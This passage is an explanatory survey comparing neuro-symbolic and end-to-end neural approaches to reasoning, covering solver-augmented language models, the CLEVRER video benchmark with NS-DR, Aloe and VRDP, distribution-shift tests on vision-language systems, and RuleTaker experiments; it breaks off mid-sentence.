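# Neuro-symbolic and end-to-end neural approaches to reasoning: what the comparisons show

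## The two approaches and how they can be compared

Reasoning, in artificial intelligence, means drawing a conclusion that follows from given information, as when a program solves a puzzle from its clues. An end-to-end neural system does this with one trained network that goes from input to answer, with no separate symbolic component. A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with an explicit symbolic component, such as a logic solver, a planner or a program, which carries out part of the reasoning by fixed rules. To test whether a network reasons better alone or with a symbolic component, many experimenters have given both kinds of system the same problems and counted correct answers. But the two systems seldom have the same starting knowledge, training data or amount of computation, so a difference in score can have several causes.

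### Symbols, networks and the return of hybrids

Early AI research relied mostly on symbols. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, proposed programs with common sense that would reason in mathematical logic from a written description of their domain. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) describe the obstacles to this approach: for almost any real application, nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge, few statements about the world are true without exception, and logic is poorly suited to raw images and sound.

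Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules that people write. A network consists of layers of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples, so whatever it learns is stored in the weights. In the 2010s, networks with many layers ("deep learning") overtook older methods in vision and speech. The transformer, the design behind current language models, dates from 2017. It uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much each word in the input should influence the network's representation of every other word.

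A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It can write out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps, called a chain of thought, matter because each one becomes input for the next. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to write long chains of thought.

Researchers returned to hybrids in response to the weaknesses of neural networks. Belle and Marcus, who both advocate the hybrid approach, point to networks' need for large amounts of data, their lack of guarantees, and their failures on inputs unlike the training examples. The two approaches have since become harder to separate. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) observe in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that developers of leading models already use solvers,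 theorem provers and proof checkers, both while a model runs and to provide training signal.

### Four ways to combine a network with symbols

Definitions of "neuro-symbolic" vary in breadth. De Smet (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, restricts the term to the principled integration of neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes any method that integrates neural networks with solvers, logical rules or descriptions of states and actions. The computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguished six types, and *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) lists thirteen for combinations of language models and rules alone. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), no taxonomy is generally accepted. Distinguishing four arrangements is enough to follow the experiments.

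A neural network can translate a picture into a list of objects with their colours and shapes, or a paragraph of English into logical formulas, and leave a solver, a program with fixed rules, to derive the answer. This largely removes errors of inference, but a translation error can still make the whole attempt fail.

The network can also guide a symbolic search. The symbolic program holds the rules of a game or of geometry and could in principle try every legal step, but there are far too many, so the network ranks the steps or proposes new ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is the standard example. Scientific American describes the chess program Stockfish as pairing a network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

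Researchers can also build logical rules into the trainable network itself. Training requires values that vary smoothly, which "true" and "false" do not, so they replace logical connectives with arithmetic. For truth values *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, "a and b" becomes *a·b*, and "a or b" becomes *a + b − a·b*. At 0 and 1 these formulas agree with ordinary logic, and in between they have slopes that training can follow. Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, built a network on this principle in which each unit learns to act as one of sixteen two-input logic gates. A looser variant adds a penalty during training whenever the output breaks a rule, but the finished network may still break it.

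Lastly, a language model can call tools. Developers give it a list of functions, each with a description and its parameters. Course slides from UNC Charlotte describe a loop in which the model either answers or outputs the name of a function with its arguments. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which can then answer or make another call. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, points out that the model decides whether and when to call a tool, unlike in a fixed pipeline. Researchers disagree about whether a language model with a tool such as a Python interpreter counts as neuro-symbolic.

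### One problem, two routes

Here is a small deduction problem. Every heron is a bird. Every injured bird stays at the sanctuary. Every animal that stays at the sanctuary wears a ring. Ada is a heron. Ada is injured. Does Ada wear a ring?

The solver approach begins with formalization, which means translating the problem into the solver's input language. Here that language is first-order logic, which can describe objects, their properties and relations, and express "all" and "some". A conclusion follows from the premises exactly when no situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. In the notation below, ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

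```
Rule 1     ∀x (Heron(x) → Bird(x))
Rule 2     ∀x (Bird(x) ∧ Injured(x) → Sanctuary(x))
Rule 3     ∀x (Sanctuary(x) → Ring(x))
Fact 1     Heron(Ada)
Fact 2     Injured(Ada)
Question   Ring(Ada)
```

A symbolic solver is a program that derives answers from facts and rules in this form. The table shows one possible derivation next to a chain of thought that a language model might write for the same problem.

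| | Solver | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Fact 1 and rule 1 give Bird(Ada) | Ada is a heron, and herons are birds, so Ada is a bird. |
| Step 2 | Bird(Ada), fact 2 and rule 2 give Sanctuary(Ada) | Ada is also injured, so Ada must be staying at the sanctuary. |
| Step 3 | Sanctuary(Ada) and rule 3 give Ring(Ada) | Animals at the sanctuary wear rings. |
| Answer | True | Yes, Ada wears a ring. |

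The problem has a reasoning depth of three, meaning that it takes three inference steps to get from the premises to the conclusion. The two columns look alike, but the systems produce them differently. The solver matches symbols, so it would produce the same derivation if someone replaced "Heron" with "P17" throughout, and it can take only steps that the rules allow. The language model generates each sentence from learned weights, and nothing outside the network stops it from writing a sentence that doesn't follow.

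If the second fact is changed to "Ada has a broken wing", a reader supplies the missing link, that a broken wing is an injury, without noticing. A language model that translates sentence by sentence may write only BrokenWing(Ada). Rule 2 then doesn't apply, and the solver returns "Uncertain" because it can prove neither Ring(Ada) nor its negation. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) paired language models with the theorem prover Prover9 in *LINC* and found this kind of failure in their own system. Given the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*, the prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula stated that Harry is a person.

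The chain of thought handles the broken wing easily but tends to fail on other problems. Suppose the facts are that Ada is a heron and wears a ring, and the question is whether Ada is injured. A plausible chain is that injured birds end up with rings, Ada has a ring, and so Ada is injured. This is the fallacy of the converse, because under the rules healthy birds could wear rings too. Olausson and colleagues found GPT-4 making the same mistake about a student's visa.

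These opposite kinds of error appear in GPT-4's results on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts. When the solver route answered "True" or "False", it was right 93% of the time, against 81% for chain of thought. But it correctly answered only 60% of the problems whose answer was "True" or "False", against 75% for chain of thought. Overall accuracy was 72.5% for the solver route and 75.3% for chain of thought, a gap that was not statistically significant, so accuracy alone would not have shown how their errors differed.

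### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed or report

A comparison of the two approaches should start with what people supplied to each system in advance. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) objects that hybrids for visual puzzles need a predefined list of attributes or rules and matching annotations, which limits them to benchmarks where such labels exist. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, describe hybrids that identify plants from photographs of leaves using a decision tree over edge, shape and texture, taken from a forestry database. A network that learns plant names from photographs alone has no such tree. Using knowledge that people already have is a good reason to build a hybrid, but it means that a higher score reflects the knowledge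 as well as the design.

Good controls can at least partly isolate what the symbolic part contributes. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) took the image network from its hybrid, added layers so that it could answer directly, and trained it without any symbolic part on the same 150 datasets with the same splits. Olausson and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution. Their language models still wrote logical formulas but had to answer without the prover. The formulas alone brought no apparent benefit, which suggests that the gains came from the prover.

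The result of a comparison can also depend on the amount of training data. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) reduced the training set while keeping the test set fixed. When the task was to add digits shown in images, the hybrid reached about 90% accuracy with less data than the fully neural system, which needed a quarter of the full training set. An experiment using only the full training set would have missed the hybrid's main advantage. The gap was smaller when the task was to count how many of the digits were a 3 or a 4, so testing only addition would have overstated how general that advantage is.

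Results also depend on the language model, whose size and generation can matter more than the choice of approach. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) used the logic benchmark PrOntoQA, whose questions have true-or-false answers, to compare the leading models of three dates: December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. Accuracy rose substantially over those eighteen months, which they attribute first to hidden chains of thought and then to reasoning models. A hybrid's win over the best network of 2023 may therefore be weak evidence that it would beat later networks.

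Even comparisons at matched model size need checking. Chen reports 54.5% for a hybrid and 60.6% for plain chain of thought on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background facts. Both results are listed under the same small model, Llama2-7B, but the hybrid also used a second model of similar size for the translation into logic. Because the hybrid lost despite this extra help, the mismatch strengthens the result in favor of chain of thought. If the hybrid had won, the second model would have been a serious confound.

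It is harder to decide how many attempts each method should get. Many solver pipelines retry after an error or take a majority vote over several translations, and chain of thought also improves with voting. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, argue that these extras obscure what each method contributes. They allowed only one pass, and their system guessed at random when a formula was malformed. Under that rule, a solver typically added less than one percentage point for strong models on three standard benchmarks. The rule keeps the comparison simple but is arguably a little hard on hybrids. A solver rejects a malformed formula immediately, so a retry takes little extra work and doesn't require knowing the right answer, and a working system would surely use one. A careful study would report results both with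 and without retries, because they measure different things.

Computation is the easiest item for studies to get wrong because it has no good common unit. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), from a neighbouring field, compared one language model working alone with a sequence of several. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on one benchmark, the sequence led by 46% to 33% at a nominal budget of 100 thinking tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). But it also wrote almost four times as many visible words at that budget, so the two did not use equal amounts of computation. At 1,000 tokens, the single model led by 55% to 51%. The study matched requested budgets because it concluded that the provider's reported token counts were unreliable.

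Running time, money and energy are better measures than token counts when part of the system is a theorem prover. So far, though, the claims about energy come largely from people with a stake in hybrids. *REASON* (2026), a paper on accelerating hybrid systems, reports that reasoning models need hundreds to thousands of model queries per decision. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, cites a planning experiment in which the hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy. Hybrids can also require heavy computation. Marra and colleagues note that some must repeatedly sum over combinations of symbols during training, and that the exact calculation can become intractable as problems grow.

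### Familiar problems, unfamiliar problems and checkable answers

A system can do well on problems like those it has seen and badly on others, so accuracy should be measured at least once on each kind. For familiar problems, the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), three hybrid methods reached 100% on PrOntoQA with every language model tested, so a tie on that benchmark is now almost useless for judging which method is better. On the harder ProverQA, the best method averaged 78.8% and the next best 73.9%.

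Distribution shift is a difference between the problems a system was trained on and those it is tested on. Wang and colleagues ran a related test with longer deductions. The standard benchmarks they used stop at about five steps. At 14 to 17 steps, the solver route kept 76.7% of its accuracy and chain of thought kept 62.2%. Advocates of hybrids would predict this, since a solver applies its rules in the same way however long the deduction is. But the symbolic part does not protect the network that supplies its input. When Stein and colleagues added faint noise to test images, too little to hinder a human reader, hybrids with specially trained image networks lost up to 21 percentage points. Hybrids that used a large general-purpose model to read the same images lost about 6.

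Whether an answer can be checked is separate from whether it is right. A written chain of thought may look like a proof, but as Chen points out, the conclusion need not follow from the stated premises, and the model may not have used them. A reader can check a solver's derivation line by line, but the derivation guarantees only that the answer follows from the formulas. If the formulas misstate the problem, the answer may still be wrong even though the proof is valid.

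Hybrids that learn their symbols from final answers alone have a weakness that researchers call a reasoning shortcut, in which the system reaches the right answer using the wrong symbols. Marra and colleagues give the example of a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, and every decision to stop will still be correct. The mistake becomes apparent only when someone reuses the same symbols in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must not hit pedestrians.

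Stein and colleagues compared a trained hybrid with a hybrid built on a prompted general-purpose model. They took the problems that only the trained hybrid solved and checked whether its intermediate symbols were correct. On CLEVR, a set of questions about images of simple objects, the symbols were correct in 14% of those cases. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, they were never correct.

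## Answering questions about videos and images

The best-known case of a transformer beating neuro-symbolic systems comes from a benchmark of questions about videos of colliding objects. *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark along with NS-DR, a neuro-symbolic system that outscored every neural network tested. In December 2020 a team at DeepMind posted results for Aloe, a system made only of neural networks. On questions about what would have happened without one of the objects, Aloe scored 75.6% and NS-DR 42.2%. Neuro-symbolic systems have since retaken the lead on those questions, though with more built-in knowledge than Aloe had.

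### CLEVRER and the NS-DR system

CLEVRER contains 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders sliding and colliding on a tabletop. The objects vary in shape, colour and material, and no two in the same video share all three. The motion came from a physics engine, a program that computes how bodies move and collide, so Yi and colleagues could work out the right answer to every question.

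CLEVRER has more than 300,000 questions of four types. Descriptive questions ask what the video shows, such as how many metal objects are moving when it ends. Explanatory questions ask which objects or events were responsible for a collision. Predictive questions ask what will happen after the video stops, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened without a particular object. Descriptive questions take a one-word answer. For the other types, a system must judge up to four options, and it gets credit for a question only if every judgment is right. Random guessing therefore gets about 50% of counterfactual options right but only about 10% of counterfactual questions. The CLEVRER scores below are per question unless marked otherwise.

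The networks of the time could describe the videos but did poorly on the other kinds of questions. The best of them, an attention-based network called MAC (V), scored 85.6% on descriptive questions and 13.7% on counterfactual ones. When Yi and colleagues also gave it the outlines and attributes of the objects, in a version called MAC (V+), its counterfactual score rose to 25.1%. They concluded that a system needs to represent the scene as separate objects and model how those objects move.

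NS-DR has both. Suppose the question is which event will happen without the grey object, and one option is that the cube collides with the red object. NS-DR handles this in four steps:

1. A neural network finds the objects in each frame, outlines them, and labels their colour, material and shape.
2. A dynamics model, also a neural network, treats the objects as nodes in a graph and passes messages between them to compute where each one moves next and which ones collide. For this question it runs the scene without the grey object.
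3. A question parser, again neural, translates the English into a program: find the grey object, then list the events that occur without it. It translates the option into a program that picks out a collision between the cube and the red object.
4. A symbolic executor, a set of ordinary Python functions, runs both programs on the predicted events and returns "yes" if the collision is on the list.

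Only the last step of NS-DR is symbolic, and it makes errors only when its inputs are wrong. The low counterfactual score must therefore come from the neural steps before it. Yi and colleagues blamed the dynamics model, which became inaccurate over long simulations, and later evidence supports them. *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) introduced DCL, a hybrid that learns what "blue" or "collide" means from questions and answers, without labels on objects or events. DCL scored 46.5% on counterfactual questions. Adding the missing labels raised the score only to 46.9%, so better labels for perception would not have closed the gap.

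### Aloe: attention over learned objects

In *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (NeurIPS 2021), Ding, Hill and colleagues set out to avoid components written for one task. NS-DR's executor contains the logic of collisions and object removal, and they pointed out that it would need rewriting for a task about, say, hidden objects.

Aloe begins with MONet, a network that learns to divide an image into objects without labels. MONet splits each frame into a fixed number of regions, called slots, and encodes each as a vector (a list of numbers). A transformer then receives the slot vectors from all frames, together with the words of the question and the option. It can relate each object to every word and to every other object at every moment in the video. One additional vector collects information from all the others, and a small network converts its final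 value into the answer.

During training Aloe also has to fill in objects that the researchers have hidden from it. Write μ(t,i) for the vector of slot *i* in frame *t*. Training replaces some of these vectors with zeros, and the transformer produces an output μ′(t,i) at each position. The additional loss is

```
L = Σ τ(t,i) · ‖ f(μ′(t,i)) − μ(t,i) ‖²
```

where *f* is a learned linear map and τ(t,i) is 1 for the slots that the network must predict and 0 elsewhere. To make this loss small, the transformer has to learn how objects move, because the best clue to a hidden object is where it was before and what it hit. Ding, Hill and colleagues expected that predicting further ahead would teach more about motion. In fact the best scheme was the simple one of hiding a single object per frame.

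The table shows the results on CLEVRER, with the labels that each system received beyond the correct answers.

| System | Additional labels | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (V+) | Object outlines and attributes | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| NS-DR | Object outlines, attributes and events; 1,000 question programs | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
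| DCL | 1,000 question programs; a detector trained on labelled objects | 90.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 46.5% |
| Aloe | None | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |

The hybrids had more help than Aloe but scored lower on every type of question, so this is a strong result for the end-to-end neural approach. Aloe's counterfactual score varied by about 3.8 points between training runs, far less than its 29-point lead over DCL.

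The claim about training data is weaker. Ding, Hill and colleagues reported that Aloe matched the best earlier results with 40% less data, but that figure counts only labelled questions. Aloe was still trained to fill in hidden objects on the whole set of videos. With half of the labels, it scored 37% on counterfactual questions, less than either hybrid scored with all of them. Without the training on unlabelled video, it scored 13%, barely above guessing.

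The same architecture did well on two other benchmarks. In CATER, a system must locate a target object at the end of a video, even if other objects have covered it and carried it. With a fixed camera, Aloe chose the right cell of a 36-cell grid 74.0% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a network that was designed for tracking and also trained on labelled object positions. The CATER results provide little evidence about hybrids because the strongest rivals were also neural.

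ACRE is more relevant. Each problem shows six images of objects on a machine that lights up if at least one of the objects is a "Blicket". The system must then say whether a new combination would light the machine, or answer "undetermined". For example, if A and B light the machine together and B also lights it alone, A may or may not be a Blicket. On a version of the test in which the machine lit up a different number of times than in training, Aloe scored 94% overall and the neuro-symbolic system NS-OPT scored 67%. On problems like the one with A and B, Aloe scored 94.5% and NS-OPT 16.1%. NS-OPT scored higher in one category, problems that require combining evidence from several images, by 88.4% to 71.2%. Ding, Hill and colleagues used the settings from CATER without tuning, which supports their point about flexibility.

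### What Aloe's objects contributed

To find out what carried the result, Ding, Hill and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained.

| Version of Aloe | Counterfactual accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 75.6% |
| Without the loss for filling in hidden objects | 68.7% |
| With attention first within frames, then between whole frames | 55.1% |
| With grid-like image features in place of objects | 32.4% |
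| With a plain network in place of attention | 9.9% |

Without objects, Aloe falls behind both NS-DR and DCL, and it does so on the other three question types as well. The test was reasonably fair, since the researchers pretrained the replacement image network on similar scenes. The third row supports the same conclusion, since the transformer did much better when it could attend directly from a cube in one frame to the same cube in another, without the rest of the frame mixed in.

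Aloe, like NS-DR, starts by dividing a scene into discrete objects, a step that Yi and colleagues had already argued from their own experiments was essential. An advocate of hybrids could call this a concession. But Aloe's objects lack most of what makes a symbol useful to a program. They have no names or listed attributes, and MONet may put the same cube in a different slot from one frame to the next. No fixed rule operates on them either, so Aloe is not neuro-symbolic in the sense used here. The experiment refutes the view that this kind of reasoning needs an explicit executor. It supports the more modest view that a network of this size reasons better about collisions if its input is already divided into objects. Finding those objects is fairly easy in clean synthetic videos, and Ding, Hill and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only those.

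### The reply from neuro-symbolic systems

If NS-DR's weakness was its dynamics model, the obvious repair was a better one. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language*, replaced the learned model with a physics engine whose parameters a computer can adjust to fit a video. Their system, VRDP, tracks the objects, guesses each one's mass, velocity and bounciness, simulates the scene, and changes the guesses until the simulated paths match the observed ones. For a counterfactual question it simulates the scene again without the object. When two objects collide, the engine changes the velocity of one of them by

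```
Δv₁ = −(1 + r₁r₂) · m₂/(m₁ + m₂) · ((v₁ − v₂)·d₁) d₁
```

where *m* is mass, *r* is bounciness, *v* is velocity and d₁ is the direction of the push. VRDP never has to learn this law from data.

VRDP's score depends on how many labels it gets. With an object detector that learned without labels, it scored 75.7% on counterfactual questions, a tie with Aloe. With a detector trained on labelled objects, it scored 80.7%. Adding labelled attributes and a rule-based executor raised the score to 84.3%. This last version also beat Aloe on predictive questions (91.4% to 87.5%), but Aloe did better on descriptive questions (94.0% to 93.4%) and explanatory ones (96.0% to 91.9%). All versions of VRDP learned to parse questions from 1,000 labelled programs, which Aloe didn't need.

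So the hybrid's advantage was in simulation, where it had the most built-in knowledge. That knowledge suited the benchmark unusually well, because another physics engine had generated the videos. Even with the equations built in, the counterfactual score was only 49.6% when Ding, Chen and colleagues fitted all the parameters at once. It reached 84.3% when they first fitted the starting positions and speeds, using the frames before any collision, and then fitted the masses and bounciness over gradually longer stretches of video.

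VRDP's clearest win was on a new concept. The researchers gave each system 25 videos to learn from, with questions about what would happen if an object were much heavier. VRDP answered 75.6% of the test questions correctly and Aloe 26.7%. VRDP already represents mass as a number and can multiply it by five, whereas Aloe has to work out from a few examples how weight affects a collision. VRDP also lost much less accuracy when trained on a fifth of the data. These results are better evidence for the hybrid than its lead on the full benchmark, though a test about mass clearly favors a system with mass built in.

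Both lines of work continued. *Think before You Simulate* (Ishay, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an improved Aloe, called ODDN-Aloe, roughly matched VRDP overall but still trailed it on counterfactual questions. The paper's own hybrid relies more on symbolic reasoning. Because simulations drift, it uses a logic program to work out which objects would be affected if another were removed, and from what moment. Suppose cyan hits green, then green hits blue, then purple hits cyan. Removing blue changes green's path from the second collision onward, but it can't affect cyan or purple. The system therefore keeps their observed paths and simulates only green from that point. Ishay and colleagues report the best results on CLEVRER with this method. *Causal-JEPA* (2026), which introduces a new way of learning object vectors, still uses Aloe to answer the questions.

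### Four tests on unfamiliar questions about photographs

CLEVRER's training and test videos come from the same generator. *Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) instead tested both approaches under distribution shift, using questions about photographs. The end-to-end systems were pretrained transformers such as VisualBERT and LXMERT. The neuro-symbolic system turned each photograph into a scene graph (a list of objects with their attributes and relations), translated the question into a program with a small language model, and ran the program on the graph.

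The first test added unrelated photographs to questions about several images. The second, called a contrast set, changed the wording slightly to swap an object or alter the meaning. The third used new combinations of familiar question parts. In the fourth, the systems trained on GQA, whose questions come from templates, then answered questions that people wrote for VQA. Each cell below gives accuracy on the familiar version, then on the changed one.

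| Change | End-to-end | Neuro-symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photographs added (yes/no questions) | 72.1% → 52.5% | 70.9% → 70.8% |
| One object in the question swapped | 89.1% → 73.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |
| "At least" changed to "less than" | 87.6% → 21.1% | 75.1% → 52.3% |
| Counting combined with an attribute | 62.6% → 58.7% | 72.4% → 70.9% |
| Unseen template: choosing between two objects | 62.6% → 1.6% | 62.0% → 46.2% |
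| From GQA to VQA (open questions) | 81.8% → 78.7% | 60.1% → 8.3% |

The hybrid's design almost guarantees its steady result in the first row, because its program checks each photograph separately and unrelated ones add nothing to the count. VisualBERT had learned from its training data to answer "no" when many of the images were irrelevant, and it did so 93% of the time. Its answers also mostly stayed the same when "at least" was changed to "less than", which reverses the right answer.

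Rewording questions also hurt the hybrid's accuracy. When "at least" was replaced with "no less than" in counting questions, which kept the meaning the same, VisualBERT stayed at about 54% while the hybrid fell from 48.9% to 23.7%, because its parser had not been trained on the phrase. It recovered after five training examples. The hybrid's result on unseen templates also depended heavily on Zhu, Thomason and Jia's redesign of the benchmark's program language. With the original language, it scored zero on all three unseen templates. It answered some of these questions correctly only after they cut the language from 33 operations to 17 so that known pieces could be combined into new programs.

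Transfer from GQA to VQA hurt the hybrid most, although its reasoning was mostly sound. In a sample of 40 VQA questions, the parser wrote a correct program for more than three quarters. The programs failed because they could not find the objects they were looking for. For example, a question might mention a mattress when the scene graph listed a bed. This stopped about 80% of programs for open questions on VQA, compared with about 5% on GQA. A transformer can still give a plausible answer when its words and image features match imperfectly, but an exact lookup returns nothing. The hybrid also could not be trained on VQA, because VQA has no scene graphs or programs.

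A more recent experiment measured how good perception has to be. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, trained a network to describe scenes of simple objects and passed its descriptions to a program that searches for logical rules. With labels on 1% of the images, the network got colours right only 22% of the time, yet the program still found the rule "contains a yellow sphere". A rule about a large blue sphere and a small yellow one needed labels on more than 25% of the images. The rule "blue sphere in front of yellow cube" was still out of reach at 25% and became solvable at 75%. Each additional property in a rule is another chance for a perception error to hide the pattern. (The section on Raven's matrices takes up systems that learn symbols without any labels.)

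### Visual programs and vision-language models

The systems that Zhu, Thomason and Jia compared are now mainly of historical interest. The usual neural system today is a vision-language model, a language model that takes images or video frames as well as text. Its neuro-symbolic counterpart is visual programming, in which a language model writes a short program for each question and an interpreter runs it, calling pretrained vision models. This removes the need for labelled programs and replaces the fixed scene graph with models that can search for whatever the question mentions. Stein and colleagues found that hybrids tolerate noisy images better when they use a general-purpose model for perception, which suggests that the second change matters.

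Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning*, describe one such program, written to determine whether two people in a picture have the same gender. It located the people, cropped the image around each, used a vision model to identify each person's gender and compared the answers. But both crops used the detector's most confident match, so they showed the same girl. The paper's system, VLAgent, adds a checker that catches errors like this before the program runs, and the system also verifies the final answer.

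VLAgent was compared with two earlier visual-programming systems, VisProg and ViperGPT, and with several neural models on four benchmarks. GQA and VQAv2 contain questions about single photographs, NLVR2 requires judging whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true, and the MME questions are about existence, position and colour.

| System | Type | GQA | VQAv2 | NLVR2 | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
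| ViperGPT | Visual program | 35.5% | 37.4% | – | 58.1% |
| VisProg | Visual program | 54.3% | 72.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| VLAgent | Visual program | 61.9% | 76.9% | 74.1% | 88.4% |
| BLIP | Neural, trained on VQAv2 | 54.5% | 81.2% | 44.8% | 82.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Neural | 70.8% | 68.9% | 51.2% | 85.7% |
| Phi-3.5 | Neural | 72.7% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 86.0% |

The best neural model led by 11 points on GQA, even though that benchmark's multi-step questions should suit programs. VLAgent beat MiniCPM and Phi-3.5 on VQAv2, but it is hard to credit its programs for this, because the models it calls to answer simple questions include BLIP, which had been trained on that benchmark and scored higher alone than VLAgent did. The best result for programs is on NLVR2, where they can query each photograph separately and combine the answers. However, two of the three neural models in the table scored no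 better there than guessing, which would get about 50%. They may have had more trouble with the two-image format than with the reasoning.

NeXT-QA, a set of questions about real videos, gives a fairer estimate of what the program adds. LLaVA-Video-7B, one of the models that VLAgent calls, scored 70.9% by itself, and VLAgent scored 74.1%. Not all of VLAgent's gains come from the symbolic part. On GQA, the plain program scored 54.4%. Adding a vote among several vision models, a second opinion from an image-captioning model and the checker raised the score to 61.9%, but also raised the time per question from 3.2 to 7.5 seconds, or to 5.1 with some steps in parallel. Xu, Liu and colleagues also showed GPT-5 failing on questions that VLAgent got right, but they selected these examples and did not run GPT-5 on the benchmarks. The comparison is therefore mostly with small open models, which are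 much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026.

Breaking a question into sub-questions can lower accuracy on simple images. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026), a plain vision-language model answered 97.4% of questions correctly on CLEVR, the still-image predecessor of CLEVRER. A version trained on other data to break questions into sub-questions scored 81.0%, but it scored 97.6% when the prompt let it answer directly. Neither model had a symbolic component, but a visual program can lose accuracy in a similar way when it divides a question that its vision model could have answered directly.

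CLEVRER is still not easy for these models. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), a small vision-language model judged 90.6% of individual CLEVRER items correctly when trained to answer directly, and 73.9% when trained to write out its reasoning in a mixture of styles. The higher figure is a little below Aloe's per-option scores, which ranged from 91.4% on counterfactual questions to 98.5% on explanatory ones. But the vision-language model has no separate stage that divides the scene into objects, so Aloe may have depended on one partly because of its scale and pretraining.

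Counterfactual questions remain the weak point. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 105 of them, each with one correct option. The model answered 37.1% correctly, and 41.9% after reinforcement learning on CLEVRER questions. The format differs from the one used for Aloe, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The trained model did just as well, at 42.9%, when the video frames were shuffled. Some of the original order can be guessed from the frames, but a model that was following the collisions should still have scored lower.

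Ishay and colleagues found that a symbolic component can help a language model with questions of this kind. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of events in CRAFT, another benchmark of simulated physical scenes. Both models were better at reporting what happened than at predicting what would have happened under different conditions. So the team used their logic program to identify the counterfactual questions in which removing an object could not have changed the outcome, and had the model answer those from what actually happened. This improved accuracy significantly because fewer questions required the model to predict a hypothetical outcome.

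## Small transformers trained on logic problems

When a large pretrained model answers a question correctly, it is hard to tell whether it reasoned or had seen something similar in training. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by training a transformer on logic problems generated by a program, because they know every problem in the training set, its correct answer and its reasoning depth. Transformers usually do very well on new problems from the same generator, but they often fail when the problems come from a different generator, contain new symbols or need proofs of a new length. Researchers have repaired some of these failures without adding a symbolic component.

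### RuleTaker

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, gave a transformer facts and rules in simple English and asked whether a statement followed. In one problem, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green. "Bob is green" follows from applying both rules, so it has a reasoning depth of two. Any statement that can't be proved counts as false. The transformer was RoBERTa, which had been pretrained on ordinary English text. It answered "true" or "false" without writing any intermediate steps.

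The team called the networks RuleTakers. The team trained each one on problems up to a certain depth, then tested it on problems up to depth five.

| Deepest training problems | Test depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 36.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

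The network trained on problems up to depth three lost almost no accuracy at depth five, so it had learned more than proofs of a fixed length. Networks trained on shallower problems did worse than guessing on deep ones. Most of the deep questions were about provable facts, and these networks probably labeled a fact false if its proof was longer than any in their training data.

Other tests gave mixed results. When Clark and colleagues deleted a sentence that the proof needed, the network correctly changed its answer from true to false 81% of the time, whereas a theorem prover would have done so every time. The network trained to depth five scored 66.6% on rules that crowdworkers had rewritten in freer English, but a network also trained on such rewordings scored 98.8%. Knowledge of English also helped. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3% when the team replaced each word with a random one, using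 the same replacement throughout but ignoring grammar.

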